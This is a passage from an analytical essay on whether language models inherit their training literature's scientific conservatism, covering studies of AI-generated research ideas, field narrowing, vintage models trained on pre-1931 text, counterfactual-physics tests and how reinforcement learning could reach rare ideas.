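Running the experiment is a way to judge an idea with less reliance on anyone's first impression. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a random idea from the earlier study, without revealing whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the project and could change experimental details but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores are out of 10:

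| | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The model ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the models' early lead disappeared, but not that their ideas were worse.

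When reviewers had only the proposals, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak baselines, high computing costs and small gains. Six model-generated ideas included ambitious plans to recruit human evaluators. The researchers replaced these plans with automatic scoring, but leaving those six ideas out did not change the conclusions.

The drop in novelty is harder to explain, because testing an idea does not change how new it is. The experts' first ratings probably included some credit for unfamiliar wording or imagined results. If so, human novelty ratings of proposals are an unreliable standard for training or checking automated judges. All of these ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the machine ones, so the size of the gap may differ for other research and newer models.

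### What else could serve as a judge?

Each alternative to a model's opinion removes some dependence on the shared literature and keeps another bias:

| Check | What it catches | Bias it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Expert search for earlier work | Published ideas in new words | Experts search the fields and terms they know, and cannot find failures that nobody published |
| Carrying out the idea | Ideas that only sound good | Favours methods that work quickly with current tools and on current tests |
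| Later citations | Good ideas that reviewers rejected | Favours large fields, famous authors and work that others can easily extend |
| Hidden future papers | Judges that cannot recognise what researchers went on to value | Treats the direction people took as the right one |

Testing an idea is the most direct way to check whether it works now, but it doesn't settle whether the idea will work later. In 2010, a laboratory could have competently tested a convolutional network on a small image collection and seen it lose to hand-designed features. Testing can therefore repeat a field's mistaken rejection of an idea and provide better evidence for it.

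Citations take years to arrive, and they can favor conventional work. *Pre-review to Peer review* found that gpt-oss-120b was about as good as human experts at identifying papers that later reached the top 1% by citations. The same model also leaned most strongly against disruptive work. So a judge can predict citations well and still mark down work that replaces its predecessors, which matters if developers use citations as a training reward.

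An evaluator can use hidden future papers by giving a model the background to a paper it hasn't read and comparing the model's proposals with the research in that paper. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, built such a test from 746 recent computer-science papers. The models usually identified the same broad topic but proposed a different research question. Sinhahajari and colleagues do not count this as failure, since the same background can lead to many good questions.

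They then had two experts compare each of 50 authors' questions with the best of five from GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. One expert found the authors' question less obvious in 78% of cases, and the other in 56%. Of two model judges, one favoured GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and the other in 52%. But a judge that scored all six questions at random, with no ties, would rank one of GPT-5.5's five first 83% of the time. The model judges may therefore have been unable to recognise the better question, rather than preferring machine-made ones. The authors' questions also had the benefit of hindsight, because a model reconstructed them from finished papers.

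A hidden paper is a fair test only if the model hasn't read it, which is one reason to train models only on text from before a past date. Even then, the test measures how well a model anticipates what its field did next, so a conservative model in a conservative field could score very well.

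## Are human researchers less conservative, and do models narrow them further?

Human scientists are conservative too, and Kuhn thought good science depended on it. At a 1959 conference in Utah on identifying scientific talent, psychologists stressed divergent thinking, the ability to go off in many directions. Kuhn argued there that scientists equally need convergent thinking, the habit of working within a tradition. He called the pull between the two the "essential tension".

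Commitment to a paradigm makes science productive because scientists who expect a precise result can notice when it fails to appear. For example, someone with no commitment to Newton's laws would have seen nothing odd in the moon's motion.

People who know the same results can also disagree about them. In Kuhn's example, the chemist Joseph Priestley thought certain findings solved a puzzle within the phlogiston theory of burning, while Antoine Lavoisier thought they were evidence against it. A scientific community can include both views, but most of a thousand copies of one model would probably take the same side. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) points out that Kuhn's argument assumed individuals working in isolated disciplines. That assumption becomes even less realistic if scientists everywhere consult the same few models.

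### What outsiders do after a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that new theories win when their opponents die. Earlier studies had found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) instead examined progress within a settled paradigm, using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

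An algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. Azoulay and colleagues matched them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had survived, and left out the stars' own papers. In simplified form, they estimated

effect = (output after ÷ output before, star died) / (output after ÷ output before, star survived) − 1

The effect on output was −20.7% for the star's former collaborators and +8.6% for everyone else. On average, output was already declining in both groups of subfields, so the second figure mostly reflects a slower decline. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers than expected that later reached the top 1% by citations, but there was no clear change in their output of papers in the least-cited quarter.

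Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream topics, but the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work. Even so, their papers did not overturn its assumptions. Azoulay and colleagues describe many small revolutions in which new ideas arrive without displacing old ones.

If deterrence explains the whole 8.6%, it prevented about one in thirteen of the papers that non-collaborators would otherwise have written while the star was alive. The stars had little formal power to block anyone. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that reviewed federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Outsiders mostly entered subfields whose star had been especially accomplished, which suggests they had not wanted to compete with a famous expert. But that is only a correlation, and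 fields with very small or very large teams may behave differently.

This kind of conservatism faded gradually. Output from non-collaborators kept rising relative to the comparison subfields for years after the death, and by the fifth year the gain offset the collaborators' decline. The cause was probably the change in incentives, since the death did not change the subfield's existing literature. A language model has no career to protect, so it might have proposed some of the outsiders' ideas earlier. But its training text also lacks the papers that outsiders were too cautious to write.

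### Older scientists and older papers

Scientists also stay attached to what they read when they were young. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, describes a study of the careers of 12.5 million scientists. As researchers aged, their papers became less disruptive but more often combined earlier work in new ways. The paper a scientist cited most had typically appeared two years before the scientist's first publication. Older researchers also pushed younger colleagues to cite older work, in their laboratories and as reviewers.

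However, the average age of the papers a researcher cited rose by only about one month with each year of their career. It would have risen by twelve months a year if they had stopped reading completely, so scientists evidently keep most of their reading up to date. A language model without a search tool or further training would also fall behind by twelve months a year.

The older scientists tend to recombine earlier work, much as the machine ideas that Chen and colleagues studied connect different literatures. But a human community also gains new members who have not yet absorbed its tastes, whereas a new language model is usually trained on much of the same text as its predecessor.

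### Computer science narrowed before ChatGPT

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured how far a whole field can converge. They collected 7,180,635 computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and extracted ten keywords from each abstract, favouring words that were frequent there but rare elsewhere. For each year, they counted the papers that shared each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

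G = 2 Σ i·xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the counts for the n keywords, from smallest to largest. G is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. Four keywords with counts of 10, 10, 10 and 70 give 0.45.

G stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. Lu and colleagues also classified researchers each year by their main area: AI, systems or theory. Across the whole dataset, 53.8% of the 918,862 moves between these areas were into AI.

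This trend began five years before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have started it. Computer scientists were already converging on a successful approach. But some of the rise in G may only reflect the changing mix of papers. If AI papers share more vocabulary than other papers do, a growing share of AI papers would raise G even if AI researchers covered as many topics as before.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that bigger breakthroughs use up ideas faster. To test it, Lu and colleagues counted a noun as a living idea once it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. They fitted a growth curve to the number of living ideas in each of three periods: before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Near the end of each period, the number fell below the curve's ceiling. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the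 neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, and severe after the transformer.

This evidence is weak. The curve has six adjustable numbers, and the middle period supplies only about six yearly counts, so a good fit there means little. Nouns are also a rough measure of ideas. "Dropout" was an ordinary word long before it named a way to train neural networks, so the method might not have registered as a new idea. The results held when Lu and colleagues used phrases instead of single nouns, but a new phrase can be a new name for an old idea.

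Lu and colleagues consider the Kuhnian reply that convergence is just normal science. They answer that a field can pursue its current paradigm and still keep the variety from which a successor must come. Their concern is reasonable, since neural networks were a minority approach for decades before they became dominant. But the researchers cannot observe a breakthrough that never happened, and they do not establish how much variety a field needs.

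A different measure also suggests that language models are not the main cause of the narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the distributions of words and technical terms in different papers. Topic diversity in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022, and in computer science it declined at an almost constant rate. Health and life sciences appeared to narrow faster after 2022, but much of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 boilerplate terms. Similar boilerplate might have affected the analysis of 38.9 million papers, which also found changes in medicine after ChatGPT's release.

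### AI tools in 41.3 million papers

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences and used a classifier to identify the 0.75% that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers, and there was 22% less engagement among the papers that cited them.

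Common methods included convolutional networks and support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes. Large language models became common only in the last few years, and most of this AI use did not involve asking a chatbot for ideas. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a scientist who took an idea from a chatbot and did not mention it there.

Hao and colleagues measured breadth by drawing 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field and finding the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest member. They repeated this 1,000 times. The 4.63% is therefore a gap in breadth between two kinds of paper, not a decline over time. Papers that share any method probably tend to be closer together, so a thousand papers that all used electron microscopes might also cover less ground.

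Science as a whole would narrow only if AI papers displaced work on other topics. The career advantages make that plausible, and Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful. Researchers could leave questions with little data for questions with more. But the study doesn't establish that AI caused such a shift.

The engagement result is also hard to interpret. If n papers cite the same work and k pairs of them are linked by a citation, engagement is

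2k / [n(n − 1)]

If each paper that cites a given work also cites two of the others, engagement is 44% when there are 10 citing papers and 4% when there are 100. AI papers receive about twice as many citations per year as other papers, so this difference could explain some of the gap in engagement unless the comparison holds the number of citing papers fixed. Papers that cite a given AI paper also cover slightly more ground than those that cite a non-AI paper. Both results could occur if researchers in many fields adopt the same tool and have little reason to cite one another.

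An AI tool can also draw researchers to neglected subjects. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied research after AlphaFold made predicted protein structures widely available. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. They found no such shift in early-stage drug development. If scientists choose subjects for which data are available, a tool that supplies data on neglected proteins can widen their choice.

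James Evans co-authored the studies of ageing, computer science and AI use, and the survey in which scientists preferred ideas like their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. Together they give good evidence that human researchers cluster around established work, but weak evidence that language models have increased this clustering.

### Could model-shaped papers narrow the next model?

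Language models could still narrow research gradually through a feedback loop. A model suggests familiar ideas, researchers publish papers based on them, and the next model learns from those papers, which makes it more likely to suggest the same ideas.

Researchers have observed the first step, that machine ideas cluster, and that scientists use models to write. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to detect model-written text, which is to have GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compare the word frequencies. But this method identifies wording and cannot show who thought of the idea, so the share of published ideas that came from models is unknown. New papers very likely enter later training sets, but how much they influence a model's research ideas is also unknown.

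Experiments support the last step, in which training on model output reduces variety. As *RAG Collapse* (2026) recounts, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on their own output can become much less diverse, an effect known as model collapse. One cause is sampling. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up. A die reweighted to match those rolls would never show any missing number again. Rare ideas could disappear from a series of models in the same way.

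However, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites criticism that many of the catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training setups. Developers can, for instance, keep older human text in the training data. A similar loop could affect peer review if models learn to judge papers from reviews that other models wrote. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) calls this "scientific-judgment collapse".

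How far the loop goes would depend partly on what human researchers do. Suppose that 10% of papers take a minority approach, so the odds against it are 9 to 1. Each new model learns only from the latest papers and squares those odds, as in the earlier example of preference training. The table shows the minority approach's share of papers over three rounds:

| Who chooses the approach | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
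|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, for every paper | 10% | 1.2% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |
| Models for half, people who always give it 10% for the rest | 10% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Models for half, people who copy its share of the latest papers for the rest | 10% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The numbers are invented, and a training set that keeps older papers would slow the decline. But the last two rows differ only in how independent the human researchers are. If people keep their own preferences, the minority approach loses about half its share and then stabilises. If they follow recent papers, it continues to shrink, even though models choose the approach for only half of the work. The rush into AI after 2017 suggests that many researchers follow the literature. Some do not, as shown by the outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died and did not cite its earlier work.

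## Would a model trained before a scientific revolution have found it?

Rediscovering a scientific revolution is a harder test for a model than rediscovering the findings of a recent paper withheld from it, because the answer contradicts what most of the field believed. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would consider a model that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

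In Newton's theory, gravity is a force between masses. General relativity replaces the force with a curvature of space and time, which nobody could have found by adjusting a number in Newton's law.

A current model that derives relativity may be remembering it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that a current model told to act as if its knowledge ended earlier still uses later knowledge. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, should have no memory of later work. If it gave up Newton's force for good reasons, that one clear case would refute confinement. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

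A model's failure to find the new theory would be harder to interpret than a success. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves, and found none. Djajadikerta recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, still believed in the ether. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. A model trained on texts up to 1900 that defended the ether would be no more conservative than many of the physicists it learned from.

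A model with a 1911 cutoff would also already have part of the answer, if its training text included German physics journals. By then Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

### GPT-1900 and its four physics problems

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a smaller version of the test with GPT-1900 (2026), a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Hla gave it four physics problems connected with the origins of quantum theory and relativity. A modern language model scored its answers, and Hla used those scores to train GPT-1900 by reinforcement learning.

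One problem was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy, which is odd if light is a continuous wave. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers energy in separate packets, each with energy proportional to the light's frequency.

GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report. That is close to Einstein's packets, but the pulses alone do not explain why the electrons' energy depends on frequency. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the idea had precedents in the old literature. Most of the model's answers failed, and they often imitated the wording of old texts without showing an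 understanding of how the phenomena were related. Hla also doubted that the apparent successes were real discoveries.

The prompts made the task easier by naming the faulty assumption, since identifying which assumption to question was arguably the hardest part of the original discovery. For gravity, Hla supplied Einstein's own starting point, the thought experiment about a person in a closed lift.

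Further training on old physics texts strengthened GPT-1900's preference for classical concepts. Training to predict text should have this effect, because those texts explain phenomena with forces, continuous waves and the ether. The result is some of the most direct evidence that a model inherits a paradigm, although it comes from one small model. The effect also complicates any test of this kind, because a model must learn classical physics well to recognize where it fails, and learning it from these texts makes the model more committed to it.

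### talkie and other vintage models

A larger vintage model, talkie, appeared in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its training used about 47 times as much computation as GPT-1900's, by a rough estimate that multiplies weights by tokens.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Comparing the two models helps separate the effect of old text from that of small size. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Transcription errors may explain part of the rest. In a controlled comparison, training on uncorrected machine transcriptions of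 old books was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same books.

Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, using bits per byte, which is higher when a text is less probable. For a 100-byte description, an increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes the text about a thousand times less probable. Talkie's bits per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise suggests that the cutoff mostly worked. It is weak evidence about talkie's foresight, because descriptions of later events also contain names and words that did not exist in 1930.

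Levine and colleagues propose testing talkie on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent, but they report no results for these. Their nearest result concerns programming, which talkie could learn only from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem, vintage models solved some Python exercises, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward and made a real but very small generalisation, writing the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

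Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is close to the one Hassabis proposed. They tested several vintage models on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%:

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
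| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The questions are in modern English, which puts the vintage models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that guesses the answers to hard school science questions is unlikely to find relativity, whether or not it has inherited the assumptions of its training texts. These failures are therefore almost no evidence of whether models inherit those assumptions.

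Vintage models seem to explain new things with old concepts. In *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), a model trained on Victorian text was asked about computers and described one as a "hypertrophied lung". But that model has only 1.2 billion weights and did no better than chance on the harder science questions, so the answer may be nonsense that happens to fit the pattern.

Bigger models may change this. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026 and estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-weight talkie among the largest. Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, whose training text covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. Comparing it with GPT-1900 could show what those extra years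 of physics contribute.

### Text from the future

Vintage models contain information from after their training cutoffs. Talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936, and it also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to long-running publications that a library had catalogued under the year of their first volume. The date filter therefore let through post-1913 volumes, which mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

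Even a tiny amount of later text in the training data can spoil the test. If one token in a million of talkie's training text came from later sources, that would be 260,000 tokens, or about two books, which could easily include an explanation of the discovery.

Luo and colleagues tested the chat version of talkie on 1,025 events after its cutoff, and it gave correct new information about 0.9% of them. By the same standard, it did so for only 53% of the events before its cutoff, so it may have absorbed other later facts that it cannot state on request but that still influence its answers.

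Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers during training, and an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists after this process. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only training responses made up of words from the old source text, plus a few function words, but modern models still helped write or select the examples.

### Current models in worlds with different laws

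Researchers can change the physics a model is tested on instead of removing modern physics from the model. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three current models 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events in a world with different physics. Each model had to work out the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases, with a fresh session for each step. A model that failed any step failed the whole trial.

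In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a pushed block stops as soon as the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
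| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

In some of the failures, the models clearly returned to familiar physics. Gemini went back to Newton's law in four of its five F = mv trials. In Decay World, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model had assumed that energy was decaying. For example, a spring that swings 10 cm should swing about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because the swing shrinks by 1% per second (10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7). If the energy shrank by 1% per second instead, the swing would be about 6 cm, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing.

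Other failures had little to do with inheritance. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five F = mv trials but failed three of them because its list of rules was badly organised. If the test had not required good organisation, the total for F = mv would be 9 of 15. The test's rules also banned words such as "density", even when a model mentioned the concept only to reject it. Some of the Aristotelian observations, such as a cart that slows down after the pusher lets go, are also true in our world. A model that explains them in Newtonian terms breaks the test's rules but may have given the better theory.

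The automated judges were also unreliable. When the Claude and GPT judges disagreed, a human check matched GPT's verdict in 14 of 17 cases for Aristotle's mechanics and Claude's in 10 of 12 for F = mv. With five trials per model in each world, the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test using equations. It took 20 laws from the history of science and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026, and made an altered version of each. Nine models had to find the exact formula from four observations. On average, they found 58.6% of the historical laws and none of their altered versions, compared with 21.3% of the recent laws and 8.9% of their altered versions.

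Memory explains part of the gap, since GPT-6 Astra's predictions for the real historical laws scored 0.64 out of 1 even with no observations. Four observations can rule out the familiar law and still leave many possible replacements, so the zero result is less damning than it looks. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models eight observations and required only accurate predictions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 65.3% of the altered recent laws.

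When shown both the real and altered formulas, the same model identified the correct one more than 95% of the time after a single experiment. It could therefore accept an unfamiliar law it was given, but had far more trouble producing one. Zhao and colleagues observed that strong models tended to fit polynomials to the data instead of looking for a physical mechanism.

Agents do better in some fields when they can run many experiments. ARIA, a British research funding agency, placed them in five virtual worlds with about five hidden rules each, for up to 24 hours (*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, 2026). GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. These results are the best of three runs, with no penalty for wrong rules. Scores had, however, risen sharply within six months.

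Success in such worlds is good evidence that models can use observations to find laws that differ from familiar ones, but it is weaker evidence that they could make a scientific revolution. SciGame's altered laws change an exponent or add a term but keep the same variables, while general relativity needed a new idea of what gravity is. The models in these tests also did not have to give up an established theory that still worked almost everywhere. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot form new premises like the one general relativity needed.

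### How much help does a later idea need?

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help a model needs to reach a later paper's central idea, whereas backtests against later papers usually report only success or failure. In a method resembling Twenty Questions, the model asks a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each answer. A guide, which is another model that has seen a summary of the paper, then picks the right answer. If the model gave that answer probability p, it counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so a surprising answer counts as more help than a likely one.

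If the total cost is K bits, then the same model choosing its own answers at random, according to its stated probabilities, would reach the idea with probability at least

2^(−K)

If a path totals 7.4 bits, the model has at least a 0.6% chance of finding the idea. If the model gave language, robotics and vision probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 as answers to its first question, and the right answer was vision, that answer would add 1.74 bits.

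Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing papers that a model recognised by title. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits per paper, which guarantees a probability of only about one in 10²¹. Mixing three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits and raised the guaranteed probability by a factor of about 18,000.

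A model may need far fewer than 10²¹ attempts to have a good idea. The probability of one in 10²¹ is a lower bound, and the true probability may be far higher because a model can reach the same idea by many routes. It is also the probability of arriving at one particular paper. If a field had a million equally good unwritten papers, even a perfectly open-minded researcher would need about 20 bits of help to arrive at a specified one.

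Some of the information a model needs to reach a paper has nothing to do with the model's preferences. For the papers it reached, Claude Opus 5 needed 72 bits on average. About 15 of those identified the research area and type of contribution from fixed lists of equally likely options. Another 44 identified key terms, which suggests that the models' initial guesses often didn't include the central concept. But Wen and colleagues did not measure human researchers, who might need just as much help.

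Post-training made a large difference. GLM 5.2 and 5.3 share a base model, yet on an easier version of the test the median fell from 100.6 bits for 5.2 to 53.4 for 5.3. Post-training can evidently make new research ideas easier to reach, even though it often makes a model's everyday answers less varied.

Most papers in any field are normal science, so these figures do not directly measure attachment to a paradigm. A better measure would be how much higher the figures are for papers that break with their field's assumptions than for equally detailed papers that keep them.

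### A fair version of the 1911 test

Measuring help in bits could also improve the Hassabis test by showing how much of a discovery came from the prompt. Suppose a vintage model questions absolute time once in a million attempts, but once in ten when the prompt mentions that time may not be absolute. The hint makes the discovery 100,000 times more likely, so it supplies log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits. A fair prompt would describe the observations and leave the model to work out which assumption is wrong.

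Modern judges can supply far more information. A score on a five-point scale carries up to 2.3 bits, so 10,000 scores from a judge that knows relativity could carry up to 23,000 bits. Most of that would be noise or repetition, but recent deep-learning ideas needed only about 70 bits. The judge should therefore have no part in training, and experts should check the vintage model's successes without knowing which answers came from it.

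A correct numerical prediction would be even stronger evidence that a model had found the new theory, because it would leave much less room to interpret a vague answer generously. In 1911, Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, while general relativity gives about 1.75. A model trained only on text from before general relativity would provide such evidence if it derived the larger figure from its own theory, without having seen it.

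The model would also have to be capable enough for its failure to mean something. Researchers could check this with a modern twin of the same size. If the twin cannot work through the mathematics of general relativity even when given the assumptions, the vintage model's failure is uninformative. The training text would also need to include enough physics. Royal Society scientific papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, though its books include some science, and all of the text comes from English-language sources.

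Finally, the test should include problems that the old paradigm could solve. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and astronomers who trusted Newton's theory found the cause, the planet Neptune. Mercury was also off course, and some of the same astronomers looked for another hidden planet, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. A model that proposes a new theory of gravity in both cases hasn't shown that it can tell when one is needed. To pass, it would have to propose a planet for Uranus and a new theory for Mercury. The test should also count every attempt and apply the same standard to several other episodes in the history of science.

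## Can reinforcement learning reach ideas that the starting model almost never proposes?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more probable, so a vintage model that questions absolute time once in a million attempts might, in principle, learn to do so routinely if training rewarded that one attempt. But training can only reward outputs that the model produces, so the idea has to turn up at least once.

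### Learning from the group average

When a program can check the answers, a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same problem several times. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then gives each answer i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

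Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It reinforces a correct answer much more strongly when correct answers are rare. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer's advantage is only 0.38.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same is true if all eight are correct. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

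1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts, this probability is 99% when p is one half, 8% when p is one in a hundred, and one in 125,000 when p is one in a million. A problem that the model always fails provides no training signal, but the model can still get better at it because training on other problems changes the same weights.

### Zero is different from one in a million

An output with zero probability never appears in a group, so no reward can reinforce it. Language models give every string some probability, but some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens at each step, which sets their probability to exactly zero.

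If the starting model has only a tiny chance of proposing an idea, whether training finds it depends on luck and the number of attempts. A training run with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each makes 51,200 attempts in fifty steps. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the idea, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 5%. For a 95% chance, the run would need about three million attempts. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that every problem in the run calls for the same idea. If only one problem does, and the model meets it ten times, the model has 80 chances to produce the idea instead of 51,200. At one in 10²¹, the lower bound that Wen and colleagues found for reaching a typical recent deep-learning paper, no feasible amount of sampling would be enough.

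The probability of proposing a rare idea also changes during training. Until the idea appears, the algorithm rewards common successes, which can make the idea rarer. When it does appear, it gets one update, which later updates may undo.

### Rewards for getting part of the way

Rewards for intermediate steps shorten the search for a rare idea, much as a click at each correct digit makes a combination lock easier to open. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but with the clicks sixty tries are enough, because each digit takes at most ten. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards for the final outcome, for each reasoning step and for each token. A reward given only at the end is sparse and doesn't show which step deserved the credit.

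A curriculum, or planned order of training problems, can help by starting with problems that need only some of the steps. Interaction with an environment helps during an attempt, because the model can use a search result or an error message to choose its next step instead of having to guess every step in advance.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL Grokking Recipe* how much partial credit can matter. They based their puzzles on Manufactoria, a game in which a small program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a new programming syntax so that the model could not have read the solutions. A model with 4 billion weights made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles of one type. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 4,000.

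Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed, and switched back to pass or fail after about 100 steps. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps before it jumped, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

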